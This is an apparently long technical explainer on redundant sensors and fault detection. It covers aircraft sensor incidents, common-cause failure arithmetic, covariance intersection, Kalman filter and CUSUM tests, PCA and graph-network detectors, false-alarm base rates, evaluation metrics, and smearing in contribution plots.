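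The A321's computers compared the readings of all three sensors and rejected a sensor's data unit if its reading differed too much from the mean. As long as units 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two in their calculations. About a minute after the co-pilot had disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected unit 3, the correct one. This misled the people looking for the fault, but it did not cause the dive, because the third sensor had only served as a check.

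After a fault message for sensor 3, technicians on the ground suggested turning off its unit if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed, and they turned it back on. The technicians then looked at the angles from all three sensors, which the aircraft had transmitted automatically a few minutes after the dive, and suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen. The pilots had been pulling back on the stick for almost an hour when the crew turned off unit 2. The controls then switched to a simpler mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

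An inspection of the sensors found no damage or contamination that could explain why they froze. Airbus told crews to respond to this fault by turning off two of the three units, which disables the protection. A later US Department of Transportation rule required flight control computers with better monitoring for blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. Reports of multiple blockages prompted the department to issue another rule requiring a further upgrade.

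Comparing sensors can also lead people to distrust ones that work. The ATSB investigated an A320 whose airspeed readings briefly disagreed. By the time the pilots had worked through the procedure for the alert, the speeds matched again, so they concluded that the angle-of-attack sensors were the problem. According to the procedure, such a problem could cause false stall warnings, so the pilots disregarded a real one that sounded during the approach.

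### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability of 0.001 of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail is about 3 × 0.001², or 3 in a million. But suppose a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three. This shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 0.001, or 100 in a million. Adding the remaining independent failures brings the total to about 102 in a million, 34 times the original figure.

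Reliability engineers call the shared fraction β, and they call this calculation the beta-factor model. The table shows how often a majority of the sensors would fail under different designs.

| Design | Majority failures per million flights, all independent | With a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three sensors | 3 | 102 |
| Five sensors | 0.01 | 100 |
| Three sensors that fail half as often | 0.75 | 51 |

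Two more sensors make the system 300 times as reliable if failures are independent, but help far less if a tenth of failures have a shared cause. Removing shared causes would be much more effective. If only a hundredth of failures had a shared cause, a majority of the three sensors would fail on about 13 flights in a million.

Even when β is only 0.003, a shared failure is as likely as two independent ones. It is also hard to prove that β is this low, because an operator would need about a million flights without a shared failure to be 95% confident that they occur fewer than 3 times per million flights.

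The model is a simplification. The rinse at Perpignan blocked only two of the three sensors, but that was enough to make the comparison fail. β also depends on how people install, clean and repair the whole set, so it is not a fixed property of a sensor.

Shared causes of sensor failure still occur in modern aircraft. Aviation Week's *Bird Strike Damage Led To Air France A350 Airspeed Incident, BEA Says* reports that an Airbus A350's airspeed readings became unreliable in May 2023 when its radome, the nose cone over the radar, collapsed. The probable cause was insufficient maintenance after a bird strike.

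### Counting one measurement twice

Backup data can also mislead when every sensor works. Suppose a program receives two temperature reports, each with an error variance of 1, where a smaller variance means a more precise estimate. If the two errors are independent, the average of the reports has a variance of 0.5. But if both reports repeat one reading from the same thermometer, their average is that same reading, and its variance is still 1.

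If each report's error has variance 1 and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2 for two reports and ρ + (1 − ρ)/n for n reports. When ρ is 0.5, the variance stays above 0.5 even with a thousand reports, while two independent reports would give exactly 0.5.

Software that ignores the correlation calculates confidence intervals that are too narrow. With two copies of one report, its 95% confidence interval would be ±1.39 degrees, which would contain the true temperature only 83% of the time. With ten copies, the interval would shrink to ±0.62 degrees and contain the true temperature less than half the time.

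The same mistake can change a recommendation. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of infection, and each of two warnings multiplies the odds by four. If the warnings are independent, the risk rises to 64%. If both come from one thermometer, only the first should count, and the risk is 31%. A program that recommends treatment above 50% would recommend it only because it counted the thermometer twice.

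Double counting can build up when programs exchange estimates. Suppose program A sends an estimate with a variance of 1 to program B, which has no measurements of its own and sends the estimate back. If A treats the reply as new evidence, it halves its variance to 0.5. After ten such exchanges, the stated variance is about 0.001, although neither program has received a new measurement. A new sensor reading with a variance of 1 would then get only 0.1% of the weight, so even a correct backup sensor could hardly change the estimate.

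### Covariance intersection

If nobody knows how much error two estimates share, software can combine them by covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997. For two estimates a and b with variances A and B, the combined variance P and the combined estimate x are

1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

x = P(ωa/A + (1 − ω)b/B)

The designer or the software chooses ω, a number between 0 and 1, usually to make P as small as possible. Fusion that treats the two estimates as independent uses 1/A + 1/B instead, which gives both full weight.

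When covariance intersection combines the two temperature reports, each with a variance of 1, the result has a stated variance of 1 for any ω. This is correct if both reports repeat the same thermometer reading. If the reports are independent, the true variance of their equally weighted average is 0.5, half the stated value.

The method never understates the variance as long as A and B are correct. The combined estimate is a weighted average, wa + (1 − w)b, with w = ωP/A. Its variance is largest when the two errors are perfectly correlated, in which case it equals (w√A + (1 − w)√B)². The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the variance is at most wA + (1 − w)B, which equals P.

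Covariance intersection gives up precision. If the first report has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 4, fusion that assumes independence gives a variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection does best by setting the first report's weight, ω, to 1, which ignores the second report and keeps the variance at 1. For a single quantity, it never gives a smaller variance than the better of the two reports.

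It is more useful when the sensors have different strengths, such as when one locates a vehicle well from east to west and another from north to south. In this case, the formula for P is the same, with matrices in place of the single variances.

| Estimate | East–west variance | North–south variance |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 alone | 1 | 9 |
| Sensor 2 alone | 9 | 1 |
| Fusion that assumes independence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
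| Covariance intersection, ω = 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The estimated variance from covariance intersection is again twice that from ordinary fusion, but the total of 3.6 is much lower than the 10 from either sensor alone.

A program that knows which data two estimates share can combine them better by counting those data only once. If the estimates have variances A and B, and an estimate based only on the shared data has variance C, the combined variance P is given by 1/P = 1/A + 1/B − 1/C. For two copies of one report with variance 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the second copy doesn't change the variance. Independent reports share no data, so the last term disappears and the second report counts in full. This method requires a reliable record of where each estimate came from.

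None of these formulas detects a faulty sensor. If two thermometers read 10 and 40, each with a stated variance of 1, covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives 25 and a variance of 1. Both the estimate and its variance are wrong, because the method assumes the stated variances are correct.

### Unlike sensors

Identical sensors often fail for the same reasons, so designers may combine different types, such as a camera, a lidar and a radar. This helps only if the sensors fail for different reasons and the software processes their data separately. The fault taxonomy of Possenti and colleagues shows how hard this is. It groups faults by cause into five categories: hardware, environment, calibration, software and synergistic faults, which combine several causes.

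The environment is the most obvious shared cause of sensor failure. Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow and dirt as affecting cameras, lidar and radar, although radar generally copes better with bad weather. Fog mainly affects cameras and lidar, so radar is a better backup in fog than when its cover is muddy.

Calibration faults are errors in the settings that describe a sensor, including where it sits and which way it points. If the software has a lidar's direction wrong by 1°, it will place an object 50 metres away almost 0.9 metres to one side. A camera with the correct settings would reveal the error. But if a workshop aligned both sensors with the same crooked target, both would give the same wrong position. Heat may cause a similar problem. Possenti and colleagues cite separate studies of calibration drift with temperature in lidar and in radar.

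The software category covers faults that occur inside the sensor before any AI model processes the data, such as a logical error or an unstable driver. Two copies of the same program will usually make the same mistake on the same input, as the A330's backup computers did on Qantas 72. Sensors of different types can also depend on the same clock or the same conversion step. Gammelli and colleagues describe a robot's software as a graph in which many components take their inputs from other components. To find out whether two sensors are independent, an engineer has to trace both through this graph to the point where their data meet. Separate hardware is not enough. Two circuits did not help on Lion Air 610 because both measured the same misaligned vane.

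In a synergistic fault, causes interact so that their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a lidar needs 40% of its normal signal to detect a pedestrian. An ageing laser halves the signal, and so does light fog. Either alone leaves 50%, but together they leave 25%, so the lidar misses the pedestrian. If the same fog also spoils the camera image, the vehicle loses both sensors, although only one has a hardware fault. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work had paid little attention to such combinations.

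Splitting sensor problems between two safety standards makes shared causes easier to overlook. ISO 26262 covers hardware, calibration and software faults, while ISO 21448 covers harm from rain or glare on a working sensor. An analyst who counted only the first group could conclude that a camera and a lidar fail independently, even though both are often exposed to the same weather.

Assuming that one type of sensor is always right is also unsafe. Possenti and colleagues describe a framework by Jin and colleagues that finds faults in cameras and lidar by treating radar as a fault-free reference. If the radar is faulty, such a system could flag working sensors as faulty.

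### Dominant sensors and hidden faults

Having several sensors does not protect a result that depends mainly on one of them. A common way to combine readings is to weight each one by the inverse of its variance, so that more precise sensors count for more. If three thermometers have variances of 0.1, 1 and 1, the first gets 83% of the weight. If it reads 6° too high and the other two are correct, the combined estimate is 5° too high. The weight is often based on how precise the sensor was when it worked, so it does not fall when the sensor fails.

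Equal weights would reduce that 5° error to 2°, but they would nearly triple the variance of the estimate when all three sensors work, from 0.083 to 0.233. A trained model can develop a similar imbalance without anyone choosing the weights. For example, the SB-BEVFusion detector relied mainly on its lidar.

Possenti and colleagues point out that combining readings from several sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. If three thermometers read 10, 10 and 40, the median is 10, which is correct, so the thermometer that reads 40 may go unrepaired for months. During that time, one more failure in the same direction is enough to make the median wrong. If each sensor has a 0.001 probability of failing per flight, the chance that at least one of the two remaining sensors fails is about 2,000 in a million, compared with 3 in a million for two failures in a healthy set of three.

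## How can a system tell that a reading is wrong?

Since a median can hide a faulty sensor for months, a system also needs to test each reading. Every test compares a reading with an expectation, such as a fixed limit, a physical calculation or a pattern learned from past data. A test can miss a wrong reading that matches the expectation, and it can raise a false alarm when a correct reading doesn't match it.

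### Checks on a single stream

Suppose a gauge reports the level in a 400 cm deep water tank every hour, and software uses the level to advise an operator when to run the pumps. The simplest checks look at this one stream:

| Check | What it flags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A level below 0 or above 400 cm | Any wrong level in between |
| Rate of change | A jump larger than the pumps could cause in an hour | A slow drift, or a bias present from the start |
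| Frozen value | The same number for many hours | A stuck gauge whose electronics still add noise |
| Timestamp | Readings that are late, out of order or too old | A clock that is wrong by a small, constant amount |

The bad vane on Lion Air 610 could have passed all four checks, because its signal was clean and moved with the airflow.

The frozen-value check also needs a limit that suits the sensor, because a gauge that rounds to the nearest centimetre may correctly report 250 all night. The check would not have caught the outdated line status in the 2003 blackout, since a power line can stay in service for weeks. Detecting that kind of fault requires a regular message along the data path confirming that the value is still current.

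Checks based on change can also miss faults that don't make a reading change faster or more irregularly. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) reports tests on recordings from a test plant that circulates liquid sodium. One detector scored readings by how fast and how irregularly they changed. When Blakely added a constant offset, the detector's AUROC was 0.5, no better than guessing. When sensors were stuck at one value, it fell to about 0.44, because a stuck sensor varies less than a healthy one and so received a less suspicious score. A detector that compared levels had an AUROC of 1.0 on the stuck sensors.

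### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter predicts each reading from the previous estimate and a model of how the quantity changes. The difference between the reading and the prediction is a residual called the innovation. The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, depending on how precise the prediction and the sensor are.

Flow meters measure how much water has entered and left the tank. Suppose the last estimate of the water level was 250 cm, the flow meters indicate a rise of 10 cm since then, and the gauge reads 264 cm.

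| Step | Formula | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the level | x⁻ = x + u | 250 + 10 = 260 cm |
| Add the prediction's uncertainty | P⁻ = P + Q | 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 |
| Calculate the innovation | ν = z − x⁻ | 264 − 260 = 4 cm |
| Calculate the innovation's variance | S = P⁻ + R | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Calculate the gain | K = P⁻/S | 1/4 |
| Correct the estimate | x = x⁻ + Kν | 260 + 1 = 261 cm |
| Update the estimate's variance | P = (1 − K)P⁻ | 0.75 |

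Here u is the expected change and z is the reading. P is the variance of the estimate, Q is the variance the flow calculation adds, and R is the variance of the gauge's noise.

The software divides the squared innovation, ν², by its variance, S. If the model is right and the errors are normally distributed, this ratio follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 6.63 for only 1% of healthy readings. With 6.63 as the limit, the reading of 264 passes (16/4 = 4), but a reading of 268 would fail (64/4 = 16). For several sensors, the test uses νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is a vector of innovations and S is their covariance matrix, with one degree of freedom per reading.

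The test depends on accurate variances. If the innovation's true variance is 8 but the test uses 4, about 7% of healthy readings will fail. If an engineer tries to stop those false alarms by setting R too high, larger faults will pass.

### How a filter absorbs a drift

A slow drift can pass the innovation test indefinitely, because the filter keeps adjusting its estimate to the faulty sensor. If the gauge drifts by d at each reading, the average innovation levels off at d/K. For a drift of 0.1 cm an hour and a gain K of 1/4, that is 0.4 cm, far below the test's 5.15 cm limit. After 100 hours the gauge reads 10 cm too high and the estimate is 9.7 cm too high, but the innovations still look normal.

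The operator then connects a second gauge that works perfectly. Its readings are about 9.7 cm below the prediction, so ν²/S is about 23.5 and the filter rejects them, while still accepting readings from the faulty gauge. The chi-square test has worked as designed, but it relies on a prediction that came from the faulty gauge.

Using both gauges from the start would help only partly. If they were equally precise, the estimate would lie halfway between them, and their innovations would grow at the same rate in opposite directions. Which gauge failed the test first would then depend largely on chance. If the faulty gauge reported more often or had a smaller stated variance, the estimate would stay closer to it, and the healthy gauge would probably fail first.

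A lower gain makes drift easier to see. At K = 0.02, the same drift would produce an average innovation of 5 cm. But the filter would take much longer to follow a real change that the flow meters had missed, such as a leak.

### Adding up small residuals

Small residuals become more informative when they keep pointing in the same direction. A CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, adds them up:

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − k)

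Here z is the residual in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up in the sum. The test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with −z in place of z, catches readings that are too low.

Suppose k is 0.5, h is 5 and a sensor starts to read one standard deviation too high. Each reading adds 0.5 to the sum on average, so the alarm sounds after about ten readings. A test that checks each reading separately, with limits at three standard deviations, takes 44 readings on average. The CUSUM test also gives slightly fewer false alarms, one every 465 readings instead of one every 370. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. If a healthy sensor's residuals tend to stay high or low for hours, the CUSUM test will produce more false alarms.

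The choice of residual matters as much as the choice of test. For the drifting gauge, the average innovation is only 0.2 standard deviations. A CUSUM test tuned for an offset that small, with the same false-alarm rate, would take roughly 110 hours to detect it, and by then the gauge would be off by 11 cm. Comparing the gauge directly with a working second gauge would reveal the drift after about a day, while the error was still less than 3 cm, because the difference between the two readings keeps growing.

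The sequential probability ratio test also keeps a running total. After each reading, it adds the logarithm of the ratio of the reading's probability with a fault to its probability without one. For an assumed offset of one standard deviation, that is z − 0.5, the same step as in the CUSUM test. The test reports a fault when the total reaches an upper limit, accepts the sensor as healthy when it reaches a lower one, and then starts again. For a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing the fault, the limits are about 6.9 and −4.6. Those chances apply to each run, so false alarms still accumulate over repeated runs.

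### Principal component analysis

When a system has dozens of sensors, engineers may not have a formula for every relation between their readings. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses data from normal operation to find the main patterns in how the readings vary together. According to Blakely, process engineers had established this way of monitoring plants by the early 1990s.

The software first rescales each reading by its normal mean and standard deviation. It keeps the few patterns that explain most of the variation, and rebuilds each new set of readings from those patterns alone. Two numbers then describe how unusual the readings are:

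T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ

SPE = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

Here tᵢ is the strength of pattern i, λᵢ is its normal variance, xⱼ is the reading of sensor j, and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value. T² is large when a familiar pattern is unusually strong. SPE, the squared prediction error, is large when the readings don't fit the patterns.

Suppose two thermometers have a correlation of 0.98, and PCA keeps only the pattern in which they rise and fall together. If one thermometer reads a standard deviation above its mean and the other reads a standard deviation below, neither reading is unusual on its own. But PCA rebuilds both standardized readings as zero, so the SPE is 2, a hundred times its normal average of 0.02.

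If both thermometers instead read two standard deviations too high, the SPE is zero because they still agree. T² is about 4, which is unusual but not extreme for one pattern. PCA can therefore miss a common-cause fault that moves sensors together in the usual way. PCA also assumes linear relations, so a curved relation needs separate models for different conditions or a wider limit.

Traditional alarm limits for such statistics depend on assumptions about the data's distribution. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) proposes ranking each new score among scores from healthy data instead. If 4 of 999 healthy scores are at least as high as the new one, the result is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.5%. This does not require a normal distribution, but new healthy readings must still resemble the old ones, so the percentage is no longer reliable if the equipment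 ages or the season changes.

### Models that estimate every sensor

An auto-associative model takes in all the readings and estimates what each of them should be. *Technical Review of On-Line Monitoring Techniques for Performance Assessment* (2008), prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examines neural networks, kernel regression and a related method called the multivariate state estimation technique. The difference between a sensor's reading and the model's estimate can reveal drift without anyone removing the sensor for calibration.

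Kernel regression is the easiest method to follow because it compares new readings with a stored library of healthy ones. Suppose three sensors normally agree, and the library holds three states, one where they all read 10, one where they all read 20, and one where they all read 30. The true value is now 20, but the third sensor reads 26.

The software measures the distance from the current readings to each stored state, here by adding up the differences. It then converts each distance d into a weight, e^(−d²/2h²), where h (10 in this example) determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

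| Stored state | Distance from (20, 20, 26) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 36 | 0.002 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 6 | 0.835 |
| (30, 30, 30) | 24 | 0.056 |

The estimate is the weighted average of the stored states, about 20.6 for every sensor. The residuals are −0.6, −0.6 and +5.4. With an alarm limit of 3, only the third sensor would trigger an alarm, although its error also affects the residuals of the two healthy sensors.

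This method assumes that the library covers every normal condition and contains no faulty data. Ahmed, Zio and Heo note in *Fault Detection by Signal Reconstruction in Nuclear Power Plants* that spillover can delay or prevent alarms. They add that ordinary kernel regression ignores the order of the readings, which makes it unsuitable for a reactor's start-up. Their version adds a second weight for closeness in time. An earlier version looked for the matching moment in the library by comparing how fast the readings were changing. This failed in steady operation, where almost nothing changes, so they replaced it with a method that aligns whole stretches of data.

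In 2000 the regulator accepted the general idea of monitoring instruments this way, but it listed 14 requirements for plants that wanted to calibrate safety-related sensors less often. The 2008 review treats uncertainty in the model's estimates as one of the most critical issues. If an estimate may be off by 3 units, a residual of 2 is no evidence that the sensor has drifted.

### Graph neural networks

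A graph neural network can also estimate each sensor's reading from the others. Its graph has a node for each sensor and links between sensors that depend on each other. Each layer of the network updates a node by combining its data with its neighbours' data. Many such detectors reconstruct the readings and raise an alarm when the reconstructed values differ greatly from the measured ones.

Researchers often test these networks on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 recorded variables. Zhang (2026), in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring*, tried to learn causal links by looking for relations that stay stable as the plant's behaviour varies, using known links as a guide. The test covered 21 faults, with 160 normal readings before each fault began and 800 after.

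| Detector in Zhang's test | Faulty readings flagged | Normal readings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its inputs | 68.6% | 4.8% |
| Graph network with links that change over time | 70.0% | 1.2% |
| Graph network with learned causal links | 82.2% | 5.9% |

Of the three versions, the causal one caught the most faulty readings but also had the most false alarms. Zhang set the limits at a 1% level for each of two statistics, which should flag no more than about 2% of normal readings. One possible reason for the excess is that limits based on a model's training data tend to be too tight for new data.

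Results also differed widely between faults, which the average does not show. For fault 3, a change in the temperature of one raw material, the causal network flagged 17.9% of readings after the fault began and 12.9% before it, so an operator would learn almost nothing from those alarms.

Zhang reports detection and false-alarm rates but not detection delays, which cannot be worked out from those rates. For fault 11, the network flagged 95.6% of the faulty readings and missed 35. At this simulator's usual rate of one reading every three minutes, the 35 missed readings could be a delay of an hour and three-quarters before the first alarm, or brief gaps after an immediate one.

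Another graph network did much worse on some easy faults. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.77 over 20 faults. For fault 4, a sudden change in the temperature of the cooling water, the AUROC was 0.515, barely better than chance, while Zhang's plain autoencoder flagged 99.6% of the faulty readings. The graph network probably did badly because it subtracts the average of each window of data before analysing it, which removes a constant shift. Blakely found that the detector based on change also misses constant shifts.

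The links the network learned did not match the plant well either. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compiled 22 pairs of variables with known physical or control connections. None was among the network's ten strongest links, while simple correlation found four. A network can therefore detect a fault even if its graph does not reliably show where the fault came from.

Some published "detection rates" measure how well a system identifies which fault is present. *Multi-Level Temporal Graph Networks with Local-Global Fusion for Industrial Fault Diagnosis* (Aryal, Modekwe and Lu, 2026) reports a rate of 96.6% on the same simulated plant, including 98.5% for fault 3. The network was trained on labelled examples of 20 faults to tell them apart. The results include no fault-free class, so they do not show how often the network would raise an alarm in a healthy plant.

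Most of this simulator's publicly described faults are changes in the plant itself, such as a different feed or a sticking valve. A high score shows that a detector notices abnormal operation, but the sensors may all be reading correctly.

### Why rare faults produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 sensors is faulty, and the detector catches 95% of faulty sensors and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. On average, it will flag about 10 healthy sensors and 0.95 faulty ones, so about 9% of its alarms will be real.

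Repeated testing makes this worse. Blakely calculates that a detector deciding every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. The last column below extends the calculation to a separate test for each of the sodium plant's 143 channels.

| False-alarm rate per decision | False alarms a day, one combined test | False alarms a day, 143 separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | About 4,100 |
| 0.1% | 3 | About 410 |
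| 0.001% | 0.03, or about one a month | 4 |

To limit the 143 tests to one false alarm a week, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.000035% per decision. If errors are normally distributed, that requires a threshold of about 5.1 standard deviations, and smaller faults would usually go undetected.

Waiting for several high readings in a row can reduce false alarms. If each healthy reading had an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, three in a row would exceed it only once in a billion attempts. But real disturbances often last for minutes, so the improvement is usually much smaller. A combined test such as the SPE also produces fewer alarms, but it doesn't identify the faulty sensor by itself.

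The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people respond to them. Checking a screen after a false alarm takes little time. But if a false alarm leads to an unnecessary reactor shutdown in the United States, it costs about $1.25 million a day, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

### When the reading is right and the event is rare

A detector can flag unusual readings, but a rare event can produce readings just as unusual as those from a fault. Suppose all three sensors in the kernel example correctly read 40, a state that the library doesn't contain. The closest stored state is 30, so the model estimates 30 for each sensor. All three residuals are 10, nearly twice the faulty sensor's residual in the original example.

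The Kalman filter has the same problem. If a pipe bursts and the tank suddenly loses 8 cm that the flow meters do not register, the correct reading fails the innovation test. If the software discards it and continues with the prediction, the next reading will also be about 8 cm below the prediction and fail. The prediction becomes less certain each hour, which widens the limit. Even so, ignoring noise, the filter would reject 23 readings before accepting one, and the operator would see a level 8 cm too high for almost a day.

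Training a detector on more operating conditions reduces false alarms but can make it miss faults. Blakely kept every condition in the training data because a detector trained only on the most common one would flag the others as faults. But according to Ammar Khodja and colleagues, if one model has to accept every condition, its normal range becomes so broad that moderate faults fit inside it. They propose a separate model for each condition, with rules for the transitions, but their published test covers only fixed conditions.

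Judging a reading by how often faults have occurred in the past can also mislead. Suppose the gauge produces two sudden false drops a year and a pipe bursts once a year. Treating every drop as a sensor fault would be right two times out of three, but it would hide every burst. Other evidence, such as a reading from a pressure sensor in the outlet pipe, is more useful. A burst should lower the pressure too, while a fault in the level gauge should not. This check works only if the pressure reading does not depend on the same faulty component or correction.

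### Scores that flatter detectors

For years, many studies of fault detection in time series used a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading during a fault, the rule counts every reading in that fault as detected. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that random guesses can outscore leading models under this rule.

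Suppose a fault lasts for 1,000 of 10,000 readings, and a program flags 1% of all readings at random. It flags about 10 faulty readings and 90 healthy ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty readings found with the share of alarms that are correct, is about 0.02 out of 1. Point adjustment counts all 1,000 faulty readings as found if the program flags any of them, which raises the score to 0.96.

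Researchers have since introduced stricter rules. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them by running no-skill detectors, such as random noise, on 250 series with one anomaly each. The table shows how often a no-skill detector reached at least 90% of the best score among six real detectors.

| Scoring rule | One attempt | Best of 10 attempts | Best of 41 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms close to the anomaly in time | 11% | 60% | 98% |
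| VUS-ROC, based on detection and false-alarm rates | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR, based on detection and the share of alarms that are correct | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The new rules therefore work reasonably well if researchers report a single run, but some fail if researchers run a detector many times and publish only the best result. VUS-PR is harder to inflate because anomalies made up only about 0.3% of a typical series, so nearly all of a random detector's alarms are wrong. It can still be inflated, since on another benchmark the best of 41 attempts reached the 90% mark in a quarter of the series. Lyu recommends disclosing the number of runs.

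Even with a better scoring rule, tests on simulated data may not show how well a detector works on real data. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 detectors on data from two real pilot-scale distillation processes. The average scores were far below those that studies usually report for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, and no method was best throughout. *NoBOOM* (2025) offers labelled data from real chemical processes, including a running plant at BASF, so researchers no longer have to rely on simulations alone.

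Blakely added the same types of disturbance to simulated data and to recordings from the sodium plant, so this comparison is more controlled. The table shows the share of disturbed readings that the best detector of each type flagged at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

| Disturbance | Statistical methods, simulator | Statistical methods, real plant | Neural networks, simulator | Neural networks, real plant |
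|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| False oscillation in flow readings | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Old readings replayed as new | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The statistical methods, which included PCA, found the drift in both places. This is good evidence that a newer or more complex detector is not necessarily better, but the test may be too easy. The detectors had trained on the undisturbed version of the same period, so the results do not show how well they would work on later data.

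None of the detectors could recognise replayed readings, which had been normal when the sensors first recorded them. A simple timestamp check could catch them if the data included the original times.

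## How can the faulty sensor be told apart from the ones it has misled?

A detector can show that a set of readings is inconsistent without identifying the faulty sensor. The sensor with the largest residual may not be the faulty one, because the expected values are calculated from the same readings. One faulty sensor can therefore give healthy sensors large residuals too, which engineers call smearing or spillover. This can send a repair crew to the wrong instrument or make software discard a correct reading.

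### Smearing in three sensors

Suppose the readings from three sensors on a machine normally rise and fall together in the ratio 3:1:1. Principal component analysis (PCA), which rebuilds readings from their usual patterns, has learned this ratio as its only pattern. Each reading is given as its difference from that sensor's usual value. The machine is running normally, so all three sensors should read 0, but the first is faulty and reads 11.

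PCA rebuilds the readings as the closest set of values in the ratio 3:1:1, which is 9, 3 and 3.

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt value | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Residual | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Squared residual | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Share of a sensor's own fault left in its residual | 2/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |
| Squared residual divided by that share | 22 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

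The squared residuals add up to the squared prediction error (SPE), here 22. A traditional contribution plot shows how much each sensor adds to this total, so the two healthy sensors would appear to be at fault. This happens because the first sensor has so much weight in the pattern that the rebuilt values follow it. A larger fault would not change the result, because all three residuals would grow in proportion.

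The last row gives the correct answer. Alcala and Qin (2008), in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, measure how far the SPE would fall if the software could change one reading to whatever value fits best. Changing the first reading from 11 to 0 removes all 22. Changing the second from 0 to 3.3 removes only 9.9. In general,

contribution of sensor i = rᵢ²/cᵢᵢ

Here rᵢ is sensor i's residual, and cᵢᵢ is the share of a fault in sensor i that remains in that residual. The values cᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of the residual projection C, the matrix that turns readings into residuals.

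Alcala and Qin proved that a single faulty sensor always has the largest contribution, or ties for the largest, if the fault is large enough to make normal variation negligible. A fault of size f in sensor j gives that sensor a contribution of cⱼⱼf² and gives a healthy sensor i a contribution of cᵢⱼ²f²/cᵢᵢ. Because the SPE can never be negative, cᵢⱼ² ≤ cᵢᵢcⱼⱼ, so the healthy sensor's contribution cannot exceed the faulty one's.

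PCA software usually rescales each sensor's readings by their standard deviation first. This would change the ratio to 1:1:1 and fix the traditional plot in this example, but not in every case. Suppose a third sensor measures the sum of two quantities that vary independently and equally. Even after rescaling, a fault in the first sensor produces squared residuals in the ratio 1:1:2, so the third sensor wrongly appears faulty. The reconstruction-based contributions are all equal, so they no longer point to a healthy sensor, but they don't identify the faulty one either.

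When faults are smaller, normal variation can also change the ranking. Alcala and Qin simulated 2,000 faults, each in one of six sensors. Among the faults that the SPE detected, the faulty sensor had the largest traditional contribution 78.3% of the time and the largest reconstruction-based contribution 90.9% of the time. These rates rose to 95.3% and 97.9% with an index that combined the SPE with T², which measures how unusual the patterns' strengths are.

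A formula that accounts for correlations does not always work better in practice. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) compares several ways to identify a faulty sensor, one of which scores the residuals with a formula much like the one above. With that formula, the system made far fewer diagnoses on healthy data, but it also diagnosed fewer real faults, and fewer of its diagnoses were correct.

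An autoencoder identified the faulty sensor in 85.7% of the faulty cases that set off an alarm. A separate model then decided whether the evidence was strong enough to issue a diagnosis. It issued one in 63.1% of all faulty cases, and 91.8% of those diagnoses were correct, so about 58% of faulty cases got a correct diagnosis. These figures might change with longer training, because the autoencoder did not meet its convergence criterion in 19 of 21 training runs.

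### Two faults at once

The guarantee does not cover cases where several sensors are faulty. Suppose the first sensor correctly reads 0, but the other two wrongly read 11. PCA rebuilds the values as 6, 2 and 2, which leaves residuals of −6, 9 and 9. The reconstruction-based contributions are 198, 89.1 and 89.1, so the healthy sensor has the largest. The plain squared residuals are 36, 81 and 81, which happen to be larger for the faulty sensors.

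The readings alone cannot show which sensors are faulty. They would fit the pattern perfectly if the first sensor read 33, so a single fault of −33 there would leave exactly the same residuals as the two real faults. Alcala and Qin's method can also test groups of sensors, but here the faulty pair and the healthy sensor would tie, since correcting either would remove the whole SPE of 198. If a common cause, such as a power dip, had affected both faulty sensors, an engineer who preferred the single-fault explanation would be wrong.

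Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, found smearing in all three of the ways they examined to calculate contributions: the squared residual, the residual multiplied by the reading, and a reconstruction-based method. They also simulated faults in six sensors and compared the three methods with a much simpler rule, which picks the sensor whose reading is the most standard deviations from its own average.

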